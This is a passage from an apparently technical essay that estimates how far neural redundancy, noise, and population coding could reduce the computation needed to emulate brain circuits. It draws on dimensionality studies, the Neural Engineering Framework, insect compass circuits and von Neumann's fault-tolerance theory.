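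The estimate also depends on how researchers sample a recording. In *Structure is in the zoom*, Amin (2026) measured how quickly the participation ratio grew with sample size in one recording of 11,311 mouse V1 neurons. The ratio grew as the sample size to the power of 0.25 when Amin added random stimulus presentations, 0.30 when adding directions of motion and 0.35 when adding neighbouring neurons. Adding neighbouring neurons gave almost the same growth as adding random ones. Researchers can therefore learn little about the brain from such a growth rate unless they compare it with the rate that random sampling alone would produce.

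Too few trials can also make the number of dimensions look smaller than it is. By Amin's formula, a population with a true participation ratio of 1,000 would appear to have one of about 333 after 500 independent samples. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) offers a correction for both limited samples and noise, and says that no earlier estimator could handle both.

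### Dimensions are not the same as variables

Simple experiments limit how many dimensions researchers can find. Amin found that the average responses to gratings moving in different directions spanned four to six dimensions. But the analysis sorted the directions into eight groups, and the differences among eight averages can span at most seven dimensions, however many variables the neurons can carry. Lehky and colleagues tested 674 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, with a richer set of 806 stimuli. Humphries reports that they extrapolated to a capacity of about 100 dimensions.

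A stimulus can lower the number of quantities a population carries at once. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that the dimensionality of activity in rats' sensory cortex grew more slowly with the number of neurons during a stimulus than between trials. If an estimate of the brain's computation is lowered to account for the redundancy measured in one simple task, it could therefore be far too low for a program that has to do everything the animal does.

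Noise has the opposite effect, because each neuron's private noise adds a dimension. Suppose 1,000 neurons all follow one variable, which accounts for a tenth of each neuron's variance, and the rest is private noise. The correlation between any two neurons is then 0.1, and the formula from Dahmen and colleagues gives a participation ratio of 91. Treating 91 as the number of variables would make the discount thousands of times too small. But private noise probably doesn't fully explain their own result. In their model, a few shared inputs could reproduce the wide spread of covariances in the recordings only if there were also strong connections between neurons.

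A curved manifold also spans more dimensions than the number of variables needed to describe it. If each of 36 neurons responds to just one of 36 orientations, principal component analysis finds 35 equally strong components, although a program could store the orientation as one number. In *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) found a smoother version of this in recordings. As a visual stimulus rotated, the population's activity traced a closed loop, so a single angle described its position.

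Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, gives the example of grid cells, which help rats keep track of their location. The activity of hundreds of these cells mostly stayed within about six linear dimensions, but it followed a doughnut-shaped surface that has only two dimensions. Updating six fully connected variables takes 36 multiply-adds, and updating two takes four. The two-variable version would need extra operations if the curved surface made its updates nonlinear, so the saving might be less than ninefold.

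In theory, variance declines more slowly across components when a stimulus can vary in more ways. According to *Energy-information trade-off makes the cortical critical power law the optimal coding* (2024), the variance of the nth component in mouse visual cortex falls as n raised to the power −(1 + 2/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the input. The exponent is −3 for one dimension, −1.2 for ten, and close to −1 when D is very large. A long tail for natural images may therefore partly reflect how many ways those images can vary.

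Finally, the number of dimensions depends on the time step. Humphries shows that in the sea slug, shorter steps gave more dimensions, because neurons whose activity rises and falls together over a second may not do so over a few milliseconds. He applies this to a recording of spontaneous activity in about 10,000 mouse V1 neurons, where 128 components accounted for 86% of the shared variance, or about 80 neurons per component. The microscope took only two images per second, so it could not capture faster changes. A program built on those 128 components would need little computation partly because it left out fast signals.

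### Neurons that serve several variables

In many brain areas, one neuron responds to several variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, although the calculations so far could be read as if each variable had its own group of neurons. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Fusi and Paninski analysed more than 40 cortical regions in mice making decisions and found that neurons rarely fall into neat categories.

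Suppose one neuron's firing rate rises with both the brightness and the speed of an object, while another's rises with brightness and falls with speed. The sum of their rates indicates brightness and the difference indicates speed. An experimenter who varied only brightness would see two neurons with the same tuning and might call one redundant, but removing either would make it impossible to separate the two variables. A redundancy discount based on brightness alone would assume two neurons per variable instead of one.

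Mixing variables in one neuron does not add precision. If a neuron's firing rate reflects ten variables, each variable can usually account for only a small part of the rate's variation, so a circuit needs more neurons to read out any one of them. This is a reason to expect large populations even where few neurons are spare.

Neurons can also respond to a combination of variables, for example only when an object is both bright and fast. This adds a dimension but no new variable, since a program could compute the combination from brightness and speed. The added dimension can still be useful because it lets a later neuron pick out that combination with a simple weighted sum. Theorists describe such neurons as basis functions, which later neurons can combine to produce many different functions. Whether the discount rises or falls depends on how much computation the program needs to do the same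 calculation.

In principle, a population can carry more variables than it has neurons. This is called superposition. Each variable has its own pattern of activity across the population, and the patterns overlap slightly. Two random patterns across 1,000 neurons typically overlap by about 3%. If only ten variables are active at once, together they interfere with the readout of another variable by about 10%, which may be tolerable. The population could carry several thousand variables in all, but the dimensionality of its activity could not exceed 1,000. A program would need to store all the variables, but it could save operations by updating only the active ones.

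### Movement signals that look like noise

When a neuron responds differently to the same picture on two trials, the animal may have been moving on one of them. Amin examined Allen Institute recordings of 32 mice and found the three strongest patterns of trial-to-trial variation in their responses to moving gratings. In 29 of the mice, at least one of these patterns correlated with running speed. In 25 of the 26 mice with eye tracking, at least one correlated with pupil size, which changes with arousal. The threshold for counting a correlation was 0.3, so some of these links may be weak. An experimenter who recorded only the gratings and the spikes would have classed all of this variation as noise.

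Dahmen and colleagues found that activity in the visual cortex of mice facing a blank grey screen switched among 5 to 11 distinct states per session, partly in step with the animals' running. On average, two states differed in dimensionality by about half or more. A program with a fixed set of variables would need enough variables for the most complex state, even if it could leave some idle the rest of the time.

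Movement signals weaken the case for a large discount in two ways. First, if part of the apparent noise is a signal that other circuits can subtract, the brain needs less averaging than the variability of single neurons suggests. Second, the neurons carry more variables, which leaves fewer neurons for each. Suppose 1,000 neurons seem to represent only orientation and drive another 1,000, with the same connection probability, firing rate and window as before. If orientation is all they represent, the discount is 10,000. If they also carry the sixteen behaviour-related dimensions that Manley and colleagues found, there are 17 variables and about 59 neurons for each. The discount then falls to 35 if every variable affects every variable in the target population, or to 588 if each affects only its counterpart there.

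Some of this loss may be recoverable. If many areas receive the same signal about running speed, a program could compute it once and use it everywhere. The program would still need operations wherever running changes how neurons respond to something else.

### What the different counts would mean for 10,000 neurons

The table applies the formula n²prT to 10,000 neurons that drive another 10,000, with the connection probability, firing rate and window used above. The calculation treats each dimension as a variable and assumes that every variable affects every other. The counts come from different kinds of experiment, and none measures the discount itself.

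| Basis for the count | Variables | Neurons per variable | Discount on synaptic events | Discount on firing decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average responses to moving gratings | 5 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| The ten-variable figure for local networks | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Trial-to-trial fluctuations during gratings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spontaneous activity, 86% of shared variance | 128 | 78 | 61 | 78 |
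| Strongly connected network, R = 0.9 | 360 | 28 | 8 | 28 |
| Natural images, 90% of variance under the 1/n law | 3,800 | 2.6 | 0.07 | 2.6 |

The rows for gratings use round numbers from Amin's eight imaging recordings, in which the average responses spanned 4 to 6 dimensions and the fluctuations around them spanned 73 to 173. Treating the fluctuations as noise to average away, rather than signals to keep, raises the discount on synaptic events 400-fold. The discount in the last row is below 1, so the program would need more operations than the mechanistic estimate, and there would be no reason to replace the neurons.

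These discounts are also very sensitive to how many other variables each variable depends on. If that number were ten, the discount on synaptic events would rise from 100 to 1,000 for 100 variables, and from 0.07 to 26 for 3,800 variables. Measurements of dimensionality do not reveal this number, because two networks can produce the same number of patterns while one needs far more operations to get from each pattern to the next.

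## Replacing a population by the equations it implements

For most brain circuits, nobody knows the equations that link a population's variables. The discount is easier to work out in model networks that researchers build to implement equations they choose, because they can either simulate the neurons or compute the equations directly. *Neural Engineering* (Eliasmith and Anderson, 2003) sets out a general method for building such networks, now called the Neural Engineering Framework.

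### Turning equations into connections

One of their examples is a group of brainstem cells that keeps track of how far the eyes point to the left or right. Humans have about a thousand of them. Some fire faster the further the eyes turn right, and others fire faster the further they turn left. In the framework, a neuron's firing rate a depends on the eye position x through

a(x) = G(αex + b)

Here e is 1 for a neuron that prefers the right and −1 for one that prefers the left. The gain α sets how strongly x drives the neuron, b is a constant background current, and G converts the total current into a firing rate. Converting x into firing rates in this way is called encoding. If the population represents several variables, x and e become lists of numbers, and each neuron responds to its own weighted combination of the variables.

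Decoding recovers x from the firing rates with a weighted sum:

estimate of x = d₁a₁(x) + d₂a₂(x) + … + d_N a_N(x)

The modeller chooses the decoding weights, d, that minimise the average squared difference between the estimate and x over the range of eye positions. Each neuron's curve bends because the neuron is silent below some current and its rate rises unevenly above it. With well-chosen weights, the bends nearly cancel and the weighted sum is close to a straight line.

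To pass the value to another population, the modeller substitutes this estimate for x in each target neuron's encoding formula. The connection from source neuron i to target neuron j then has the weight α_j e_j d_i, a product like the one in the engineered link described earlier. If the target should receive x² instead of x, the modeller solves for different decoding weights that make the sum match x². The source neurons and their tuning curves stay the same. For example, Nengo's *NEF summary*, part of the documentation for a simulator based on the framework, decodes the square of a changing signal from 30 neurons that encode the signal itself. A population can also send its output back to itself and, with suitable weights, follow a differential equation, such as one that holds a value steady.

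*A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework* (Stewart, 2012) compares the method to a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The modeller specifies the neurons, the values and the functions, and the method calculates the connections. Stewart and his colleagues used it to build Spaun, a model of 2.5 million neurons that performs eight tasks, taking images as input and writing its answers with a simulated arm.

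A program can keep every neuron and still do less arithmetic if the weights have the right structure. Wärnberg and Kumar built one of their two-variable networks with this framework. Its 1,000 neurons have a million possible connections, but 2,000 encoding numbers and 2,000 decoding numbers determine all the weights. A program can decode the two variables and encode them again with 4,000 multiply-adds, instead of the million needed to use the full set of weights. This works only if all the connections have this structure. Wärnberg and Kumar also tested a method that adds a second set of connections with random weights, and a program could not shorten the arithmetic for those in the same way.

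### Two sources of error

The estimate differs from the true value for two reasons. If σ² is the variance of the noise in each neuron's firing rate and the noise is independent, then, up to a constant factor,

error = average of (x − Σdᵢaᵢ(x))² + σ²Σdᵢ²

Eliasmith and Anderson call the first term distortion. It measures how far the weighted sum of the tuning curves differs from the desired line, and it would remain even if the neurons had no noise. The second term is the noise that passes through the decoding weights.

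The noise term falls as 1/N, in line with the averaging law, and distortion falls faster. In Eliasmith and Anderson's simulations of the eye-position cells, distortion fell as 1/N², and as 1/N⁴ when they left noise out. Distortion falls more slowly with noise included because the weights that fit the line best can be large and opposite in sign, so that their contributions nearly cancel. Such weights would amplify any noise, so the method accepts a slightly worse fit to keep them small.

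Beyond about ten neurons, noise was the larger source of error. With 10% noise in each neuron, about 100 neurons reduced the total error to around 1%.

How quickly distortion falls also depends on how the modeller chooses the weights. Nicola, Tripp and Scott derive a formula for the weights that avoids solving a large optimisation problem. With these weights, the mean square error in the computed function falls only as 1/N, even without noise.

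More complicated functions need more neurons. In a programming notebook, Eliasmith estimates how many neurons it takes to compute a function of one variable between −1 and 1 when the noise is 10% of the maximum firing rate. For x², he estimates that about 249 neurons are enough for a mean square error of 0.001, and a test population of that size had an error of 0.0005. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons for every function he tested. Based on his fitted curves, a straight line would need about 76 neurons for an error of 0.001. A sixth-degree polynomial, which a computer can evaluate with six multiply-adds, would need about 2,900, though that figure extrapolates beyond his largest simulations, which had 1,024 neurons.

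In these models, the number of neurons depends on both what the circuit computes and how precisely it represents its input. A researcher who found 2,900 neurons encoding one value might conclude that nearly all were spare copies, even though the circuit needed them to compute a complicated function at that level of noise.

### Diverse neurons as basis functions

A basis is a set of functions whose weighted sums can produce many other functions. Neurons' tuning curves can serve as a basis, which is why a circuit would need more than one neuron per variable even if its neurons were perfectly reliable.

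Suppose ten noise-free neurons have thresholds at −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 0.8. Each is silent when x is below its threshold and fires at a rate that rises linearly with x above it. Between −1 and 1, a weighted sum of their rates, plus a constant, can form any chain of ten straight segments that join at the thresholds. With the right weights, the chain stays within 0.01 of x². With twenty neurons, whose thresholds are 0.1 apart, it stays within 0.0025. Doubling the number of neurons divides the error by four and the squared error by sixteen, which is the 1/N⁴ law that Eliasmith and Anderson found for noise-free neurons.

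Ten neurons with the same threshold could not do this, because adding copies of a curve only makes the same curve taller. Eliasmith and Anderson compared four kinds of population that differed in how varied their neurons were. The population with nearly identical curves gave the least accurate estimate of x, and adding neurons helped little. A population of identical curves shifted along the range gave good estimates when it was small, but beyond about 100 neurons, populations with varied curves were more accurate. Curves drawn at random were almost as good as evenly spaced ones. Eliasmith and Anderson suggest that brains have irregular neurons because specifying each one precisely would gain little.

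The shape of the tuning curves determines which functions a population computes well. Broad, nearly straight curves, like those of the eye-position cells, work well for functions that are straight or bend gently. Bell-shaped curves are better for functions that rise and fall several times. In both cases, the finer details of a function depend on small differences between the neurons' curves, and no weighted sum can recover those details once the noise is larger than the differences.

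The number of functions grows quickly with the number of variables. Two variables have three products of degree two (x², xy and y²), ten have 55, and a hundred have 5,050. Ten variables have 220 products of degree three. Eliasmith and Anderson conclude that computing complicated functions of many variables takes a very large number of neurons. A program that stores the variables can compute only the products it needs, so it may save a lot of computation even where no two neurons are copies of each other.

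### The product of two numbers

Multiplication is a useful test case because brains seem to do it in many places. Eliasmith and Anderson mention neurons in the locust's visual system whose responses follow the product of an object's speed across the eye and a function of its size.

Neurons that simply add up their inputs cannot multiply x by y if one population encodes x and another encodes y. The effect of a change in x on the sum would be the same whatever the value of y, but in a product it depends on y. The network therefore needs a middle population whose neurons respond to combinations of x and y. One way to see how this helps is to write the product as a difference of squares:

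xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)²

Ten of the noise-free neurons described above could compute each square, so 20 middle neurons would be enough to compute the product to within 0.01. They would need 40 connections to receive x and y and 20 to send the result to one output neuron, or 60 in all.

Eliasmith and Anderson's spiking network is much larger. It has 200 neurons for x, 200 for y, 400 in the middle population and 200 for the product, z. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next population, there are 80,000 connections each from x to the middle, from y to the middle, and from the middle to z.

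The operation count also depends on firing rates. At an assumed average of 50 spikes per second, the 240,000 synapses carry 12 million synaptic events per second.

 At one FLOP per event and Carlsmith's low figure of 100 FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions, simulating the network takes 12.1 million FLOP/s.

The direct version multiplies x by y. To respond as slowly as the network, it also has to smooth x, y and the result over time, as synapses do. Each smoothing step takes one multiply-add, for a total of four operations per update. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), Eliasmith usually updates his simulations every millisecond, which gives 4,000 FLOP/s here. Nengo's direct mode makes this kind of replacement by computing a population's function without simulating any neurons.

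| | Every synapse | Same neurons, decoding then encoding | Direct computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons simulated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Weights stored | 240,000 | 1,800 | 0 |
| FLOP/s for connections | 12,000,000 | about 1,040,000 | 4,000 |
| FLOP/s for firing decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Discount | 1 | 11 | 3,000 |

The middle column keeps all 1,000 neurons and their spikes but uses the shortcut that the structure of the weights allows. The rest of the saving comes from dropping the neurons.

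The discount of 3,000 depends on firing rates well above the brain's average. At one spike per second, the spiking network would need 340,000 FLOP/s, and the discount would be 85. But the 200 neurons for x would then fire only 20 spikes in a tenth of a second. The formula for independent Poisson neurons gives a relative error of 22% for that many spikes, compared with 3% at 50 spikes per second. A network with such low rates would need many more neurons to match the precision of the faster one, which would raise the discount again.

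Noise and spikes account for most of the saving, since the idealised network of noise-free neurons needs 60 connections where the spiking network has 240,000. Replacing those 60 connections with a single multiplication reduces the count further, but only because it takes many simple parts to build one arithmetic unit. Carlsmith's count of transistors overestimated the work of a graphics chip for the same reason.

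The model also lets a single neuron have both positive and negative output weights, whereas a real neuron's outgoing connections are generally either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Eliasmith and Anderson show how to meet this constraint by adding a population of inhibitory neurons. In a circuit that passes on a value, the typical error was 0.0044 with the original mixed weights and 0.0085 with the added neurons. The modified circuit's error rose to 0.16 without the inhibitory neurons. A computer can store negative numbers, so it needs no counterpart to these neurons.

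On the other hand, the brain may multiply with fewer neurons than the model. Inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can have a combined effect that differs from their sum, so a single neuron might replace the middle population. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Eliasmith's models of attention needed more neurons than seemed biologically realistic, and would need far fewer if dendrites could perform such operations. He thought including these operations might double the computation for a given network. If the brain does multiply this way, its circuits have fewer neurons to remove than these models do, and a program would save less computation by replacing them.

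Some proposed mechanisms for multiplication would need more hardware. Neurons could multiply x and y by detecting when spikes from each arrive together, but Eliasmith and Anderson point out that each output neuron would then have to compare every x neuron with every y neuron. With 200 neurons in each population, that is 40,000 pairs per output neuron and 8 million in total, which they consider unrealistic.

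### A circuit that nobody designed

Spaun and the multiplication network were built from equations, so those equations can replace them. They show how much this replacement would reduce the computation if the brain worked the same way, but they are not evidence that it does. To get that evidence, researchers have to start with a real circuit and look for the equations it implements.

Bruno, Frost and Humphries (2017), in *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion*, tried this with the sea slug *Aplysia*. They removed the nervous systems of ten animals and stimulated a tail nerve in each, which set off the neural rhythm of an escape. From each nervous system they recorded 120 to 180 neurons, about a tenth of the network that controls crawling. As in the earlier sea slug recordings, a few dimensions captured most of the variance. Within them, the activity went round a loop that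 slowly shrank, forming a spiral. The activity settled into much the same loop after each stimulation and returned to it after straying briefly.

The spiral alone was enough to predict the activity of the motor neurons, which drive the muscles, but individual neurons varied in how much they took part from one escape to the next. We would expect this if the circuit depended on a few shared variables rather than on particular cells. Simulating the spiral also takes little computation. In its simplest form it has two variables, and each update takes four multiply-adds.

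The sea slug is a favourable case because its rhythm repeats only every 10 to 15 seconds and the network has one main job during an escape. Predicting the motor neurons' activity from recordings is also easier than replacing the network with a program that controls a moving animal. Such a program would have to respond to the ground and obstacles, which the isolated nervous systems never encountered.

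### Heading in flies and mammals

Another approach is to compare two animals that represent the same quantity with very different numbers of neurons. If the smaller circuit represents it well, the larger one may have more neurons than necessary. For example, both fruit flies and mammals have neurons that signal which way the animal is facing. The fly has a few dozen, while mammals have far more, spread over several brain regions.

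Theorists usually explain such circuits with the ring attractor model, which arranges the neurons in a circle by the heading at which each fires most. Neurons close together on the ring excite one another, and those farther apart inhibit one another, so activity gathers in a single bump whose position represents the animal's heading. The bump stays in place when the animal stands still, and signals about turning push it around the ring.

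In theory, a ring with few neurons should track heading poorly. The bump should settle at a limited number of positions, drifting to the nearest one whenever the animal stops, and slow turns should not move it. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) looked for these signs in flies walking on a floating ball in the dark and found none. When a fly stopped, the bump usually stayed where it was, in some cases for several seconds, and in several flies it followed turns smoothly at every heading.

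They then showed mathematically that a ring of only four neurons can hold any heading, as long as the excitation between neurons has exactly the right strength. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 such strengths. With six neurons, for example, they are 2.4, 4 and 12 in the model. At any of these strengths, the bump can rest at any heading, but at values in between it drifts to one of six headings, 60 degrees apart.

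Larger rings need less exact tuning. For a given strength of excitation, the tuning error a ring can have and still perform well grows in proportion to its number of neurons. More excitation strengths also work in larger rings, so the total range of suitable settings grows at least as fast as the square of the number of neurons.

Noorman and colleagues caution that the fly may not rely on this kind of tuning. Their model leaves out many details of the real circuit, some of which might solve the problem differently, and nobody knows how accurate the compass is when the fly moves freely. But other insects probably have similarly small compass circuits, including bees, which navigate better than flies, so having few cells does not seem to prevent an insect from finding its way.

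### Drift in noisy memory circuits

Noise matters more when a circuit has to remember a value than when it only passes it on. Once the input is gone, nothing pushes the bump of activity back to the correct position after a random disturbance. *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory stored as* explains that the stored value then follows a random walk. Its error variance grows in proportion to time, so the typical error after four seconds is twice the error after one.

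In Noorman and colleagues' simulations, the variance also falls in proportion to the number of neurons. A network would need ten times as many neurons to remember a value for ten times as long with the same error.

The value stored in even a very large network can drift noticeably. *Slow diffusive dynamics in a chaotic balanced neural network* describes a model with 100,000 neurons in each population. After one second, the stored value had typically moved by about 0.01 on a scale from −0.2 to 0.2, or a fortieth of the range. More neurons would reduce the drift, but a brain could also reduce it without adding cells if its neurons or synapses responded more slowly, or if its neurons fired more regularly.

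If a population needs 100,000 neurons only to keep a value stable for a few seconds, a program can leave out all the computation that maintains it, because a number in a computer's memory does not drift and storing it takes no arithmetic. This is among the clearer cases for a large discount.

### What the extra mammalian cells might do

Some of the extra cells in mammals could serve this purpose. But a mammal can correct its heading whenever it sees a familiar landmark, so it may not need to remember a heading without help for very long. The extra cells could also make the circuit less sensitive to imprecise connections or to the loss of a few neurons. A program would not need them for any of these purposes.

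The additional cells might also do work that the fly's compass neurons do not. Head-direction cells in mammals receive signals from several senses, and in some brain regions they help align the animal's sense of direction with what it sees. Noorman and colleagues suggest that if a few neurons can hold one variable, large networks could hold more variables, or more complicated ones, than theorists had thought. A program that replaced the cells would have to do any such work too, even if tracking heading alone requires only a few neurons.

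The difference in cell numbers is therefore a poor guide to the discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mammal had 10,000 head-direction cells and a fly had 50. The ratio, 200, would be the discount on firing decisions only if both circuits did the same job with the same precision and the fly had no spare cells of its own. Researchers would have to test both animals on the same task, for example by measuring how far their heading signals drift during a minute in the dark. They would also have to count the other neurons that each animal uses to update its heading.

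The four neurons in Noorman and colleagues' proof also differ from cells in a mammal's brain because each has a firing rate that can take any value and that the other neurons receive exactly. A neuron that fires a few spikes per second cannot transmit its rate that precisely in the time an animal takes to turn its head, so each of the four might have to be replaced by a group of spiking neurons.

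## How much redundancy noise requires in theory

If parts fail at a known rate, theorists can calculate how many a redundant group needs to do the work of reliable ones. If the brain uses about as many neurons as an efficient design would, the calculated number limits how far noise can lower estimates of the brain's operation count. If it uses many more, the need to overcome noise explains only some of them.

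### Von Neumann's bundles

The question goes back to John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956. His model neurons are logic gates that receive yes-or-no signals and output one such signal. Each gate's output is wrong with a small probability ε, independently of the other gates.

Errors accumulate in a long chain of gates. Suppose a signal passes through gates that should leave it unchanged, but each reverses it 0.5% of the time. The signal is right 95% of the time after 10 gates, 68% after 100, and barely more than half the time after 500.

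Voting can prevent this. A majority organ is a gate with three inputs that outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. If three copies of a machine are each wrong with probability η, the vote is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each gate has a probability ε = 0.5% of failing, a vote reduces an error rate of 5% to 1.2%. But the result can never be more reliable than the last gate. Von Neumann's first design triples the number of parts for each step of the calculation, so a 160-step calculation would need about 2e76 times as many parts, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

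His second design, multiplexing, replaces every line with a bundle of N lines that all carry the same signal. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of the lines are active and no if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a failure.

N copies replace each gate, and each copy takes one line from every input bundle. This stage can increase the share of wrong lines. If 2% of the lines in each of two input bundles are wrong, about 4% of the output lines may be wrong, even before the gates add their own errors.

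A second stage therefore restores the signal by shuffling the output lines and feeding them in threes to majority organs. If a fraction α of the lines is active, each majority organ is active with probability 3α² − 2α³. A bundle with 80% of its lines active goes to 90% after one round and 97% after two, while one at 20% goes to 10% and then 3%. The shuffling is essential because lines that branch from the same gate share its errors, and a majority organ that received three copies of one error would output that error.

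Von Neumann calculated failure rates for gates that output no only when both inputs are yes, with ε at 0.5%. (An editor's recalculation gives somewhat higher rates.)

| Lines per bundle | Chance that one operation fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7e-2 |
| 3,000 | 2.5e-4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0e-6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6e-10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8e-19 |
| 25,000 | 1.2e-23 |

Large bundles are extremely reliable but take a lot of hardware, because each original gate becomes 3N gates. If ε exceeds 1.07%, no bundle size makes this design reliable.

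To apply the figures to the brain, he assumed 1e13 basic parts, including the endings of nerve fibres, each operating ten times per second, and allowed one serious error in 10,000 years. This requires bundles of about 28,000 lines. He noted that the number of basic parts would then have to be divided by 28,000, which is in effect an early population discount. With that many fewer parts to keep reliable, 23,000 lines would be enough. Allowing a serious error every six months would reduce the number only to 19,000.

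Von Neumann did not conclude that the brain works this way. He thought that a signal might cross only about ten synapses from the senses to the muscles, which gives errors little chance to accumulate. Nerve fibres also seemed to carry quantities in their firing rates, unlike the yes-or-no lines in his scheme. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy that his scheme required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. A gate that fails once in 200 operations is far more reliable than a synapse that fails nine times in ten.

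### Limits for any noisy circuit

Later theorists asked how many gates the best possible design would need. Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved that if a perfect circuit can do a calculation with s gates, a noisy circuit can do it reliably with on the order of s log s gates, provided its gates fail rarely enough. The redundancy therefore grows only as the logarithm of the perfect circuit's size.

They also stated that some functions need this much redundancy, but their proof contained errors. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) gave a correct proof for the parity function, whose output is yes when an odd number of its inputs are yes. Parity is hard to protect because a mistake about any single input reverses the answer.

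Suppose a circuit computes the parity of a million inputs, each carried on three wires, and each wire fails 1% of the time. The chance that all three of an input's wires fail is one in a million, so on average this happens to one input. The parity is then wrong at least 43% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The number of wires each input needs to keep the parity reliable grows as the logarithm of the number of inputs.

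Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, extended the result to other functions. They showed that a function with sensitivity s needs on the order of s log s noisy gates, where sensitivity is the largest number of inputs that could each reverse the answer if changed alone. The logarithmic factor is the worst case. Many functions are much less sensitive than parity, and Pippenger and colleagues point out that a broad class of them needs only a constant multiple of the original gates.

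There is also an amount of noise that no design can overcome. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), Evans and Schulman proved that reliable computation is impossible if gates with k inputs fail with a probability above

(1 − 1/√k)/2

This limit on a gate's error rate is 15% for gates with two inputs, 21% for three and 48% for 1,000, but the exact threshold can be lower. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) establishes a threshold of about 8.9% for formulas built from two-input gates, and conjectures that it holds for all circuits of such gates. Formulas are circuits where each gate sends its output to only one other gate. Since a neuron can have thousands of inputs, these limits alone do not show that neurons are too noisy to compute reliably.

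For the brain, the logarithm is small. At the high end of Carlsmith's range, 1e15 synaptic events occur per second, and the natural logarithm of 1e15 is about 35. Over an 80-year life, there would be about 2.5e24 events, and the logarithm would be 56. But the redundancy is the logarithm times a constant, which can be large. The number of lines in each of von Neumann's bundles is about 500 times the logarithm of the ratio of the number of steps to the acceptable chance of failure. For 1e15 steps and a 1% chance of any failure, that is about 20,000 lines.

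The constant depends on the parts and the design. If the final vote were perfect, 19 copies of a gate that fails 0.5% of the time would reduce the chance of a wrong majority below 1e-17, which is reliable enough for the same task. Von Neumann's design needs about a thousand times as many copies, largely because its voters are as unreliable as its other gates and because a 0.5% failure rate is close to half the maximum it can tolerate. The logarithmic law is therefore compatible with a discount by a factor of thousands, but it implies that an efficient brain would need only slightly more redundancy if it performed a thousand times as many operations.

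### Why analog values are different

These bounds apply to signals with only two correct values. If 90% of the lines in a bundle are active, a restoring stage can push that fraction back towards 100%, because 90% is not one of the correct values. If the fraction instead represented a brightness between 0 and 1, 90% might be correct, and pushing it towards 100% would destroy information.

Von Neumann considered an analog system in which a bundle of lines represents a number by the fraction of its lines that are active. Simple wiring can then average two numbers or compute one minus their product. But a bundle of N lines can represent numbers only in steps of 1/N, and operations raise the error to about 1/√N. With 20,000 lines, the error is about 1% per operation, so after a moderate number of operations the values would be closer to random numbers than to the right answers.

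Von Neumann suggested a compromise in which a restoring stage moves each value to the nearest of several permitted levels. This prevents small errors from accumulating, but limits precision to the distance between levels. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) studies signals with more than two values, a case he had left open.

Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, describe the same difficulty in artificial neurons. Using N copies of a neuron makes yes-or-no errors exponentially rarer, but it reduces analog noise with a standard deviation of σ only to σ/√N. They prove that noisy analog neurons can still carry out yes-or-no calculations reliably with a better code than repetition, as long as the noise stays below a threshold. A calculation with s gates then needs on the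 order of s log(s/δ) neurons, where δ is the acceptable chance of error.

So the logarithmic law can hold for analog parts when the values they represent are discrete. For continuous values, the required redundancy could be higher or lower. A brain that averaged across neurons would need far more of them for high precision, but it may not need high precision, since a brightness estimate that is off by 1% is still useful, unlike a reversed bit.

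### Why plain averaging is a poor code

Suppose ten neurons could each signal yes or no without error. If a downstream circuit averages their signals, only the number of active neurons matters, so the group can signal 11 values, from 0 to 10. If the circuit also takes account of which neurons are active, the group can signal 1,024 values. With twenty neurons, the first number would rise to 21 and the second to more than a million.

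Noise reduces both numbers, but a good code keeps much of the advantage. Information theory shows that if the noise in each channel is independent, the number of bits a group can reliably send grows in proportion to the number of channels. Averaging 1,000 neurons gains only about 5 bits over one neuron. If a better code carried a tenth of a bit per neuron, the group could send 100 bits.

In the model by Azeredo da Silveira and Berry described earlier, the right pattern of correlated noise also raised the information per neuron by a factor of ten or more. So a large group of noisy neurons may be far more precise, or carry far more variables, than we would expect from averaging, depending on how the neurons coordinate and how other circuits read them.

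### Networks that correct their own errors

The balanced spiking network by Boerlin and colleagues, described earlier, is one example of coordination. Its neurons fire only to correct a shared estimate, and the error falls as 1/N. Each neuron's voltage follows the gap between the true value and that estimate. In the simplest version, the voltages of neurons with the same role rise together as the estimate fades, and tiny disturbances determine which neuron fires first. Each neuron's spikes therefore look random, even though the group's spikes are evenly spaced.

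In one simulation, the researchers delayed a single spike by a millisecond, which completely changed the order of all later spikes. Such changes don't affect the network's estimate, because it depends only on some suitable neuron firing at the right time.

To see why the error is so small, suppose the neurons together fire 1,000 spikes per second, and the effect of each spike on the estimate fades with a time constant of a tenth of a second. The estimate is then based on the equivalent of about 100 spikes. One more spike changes it by about 1%, and a neuron fires as soon as its spike would reduce the error, so the error stays within about half a percent. Independent Poisson neurons with the same firing rates would have a typical error of 7%. With ten times as many neurons, the errors would be about 0.05% and 2.2%.

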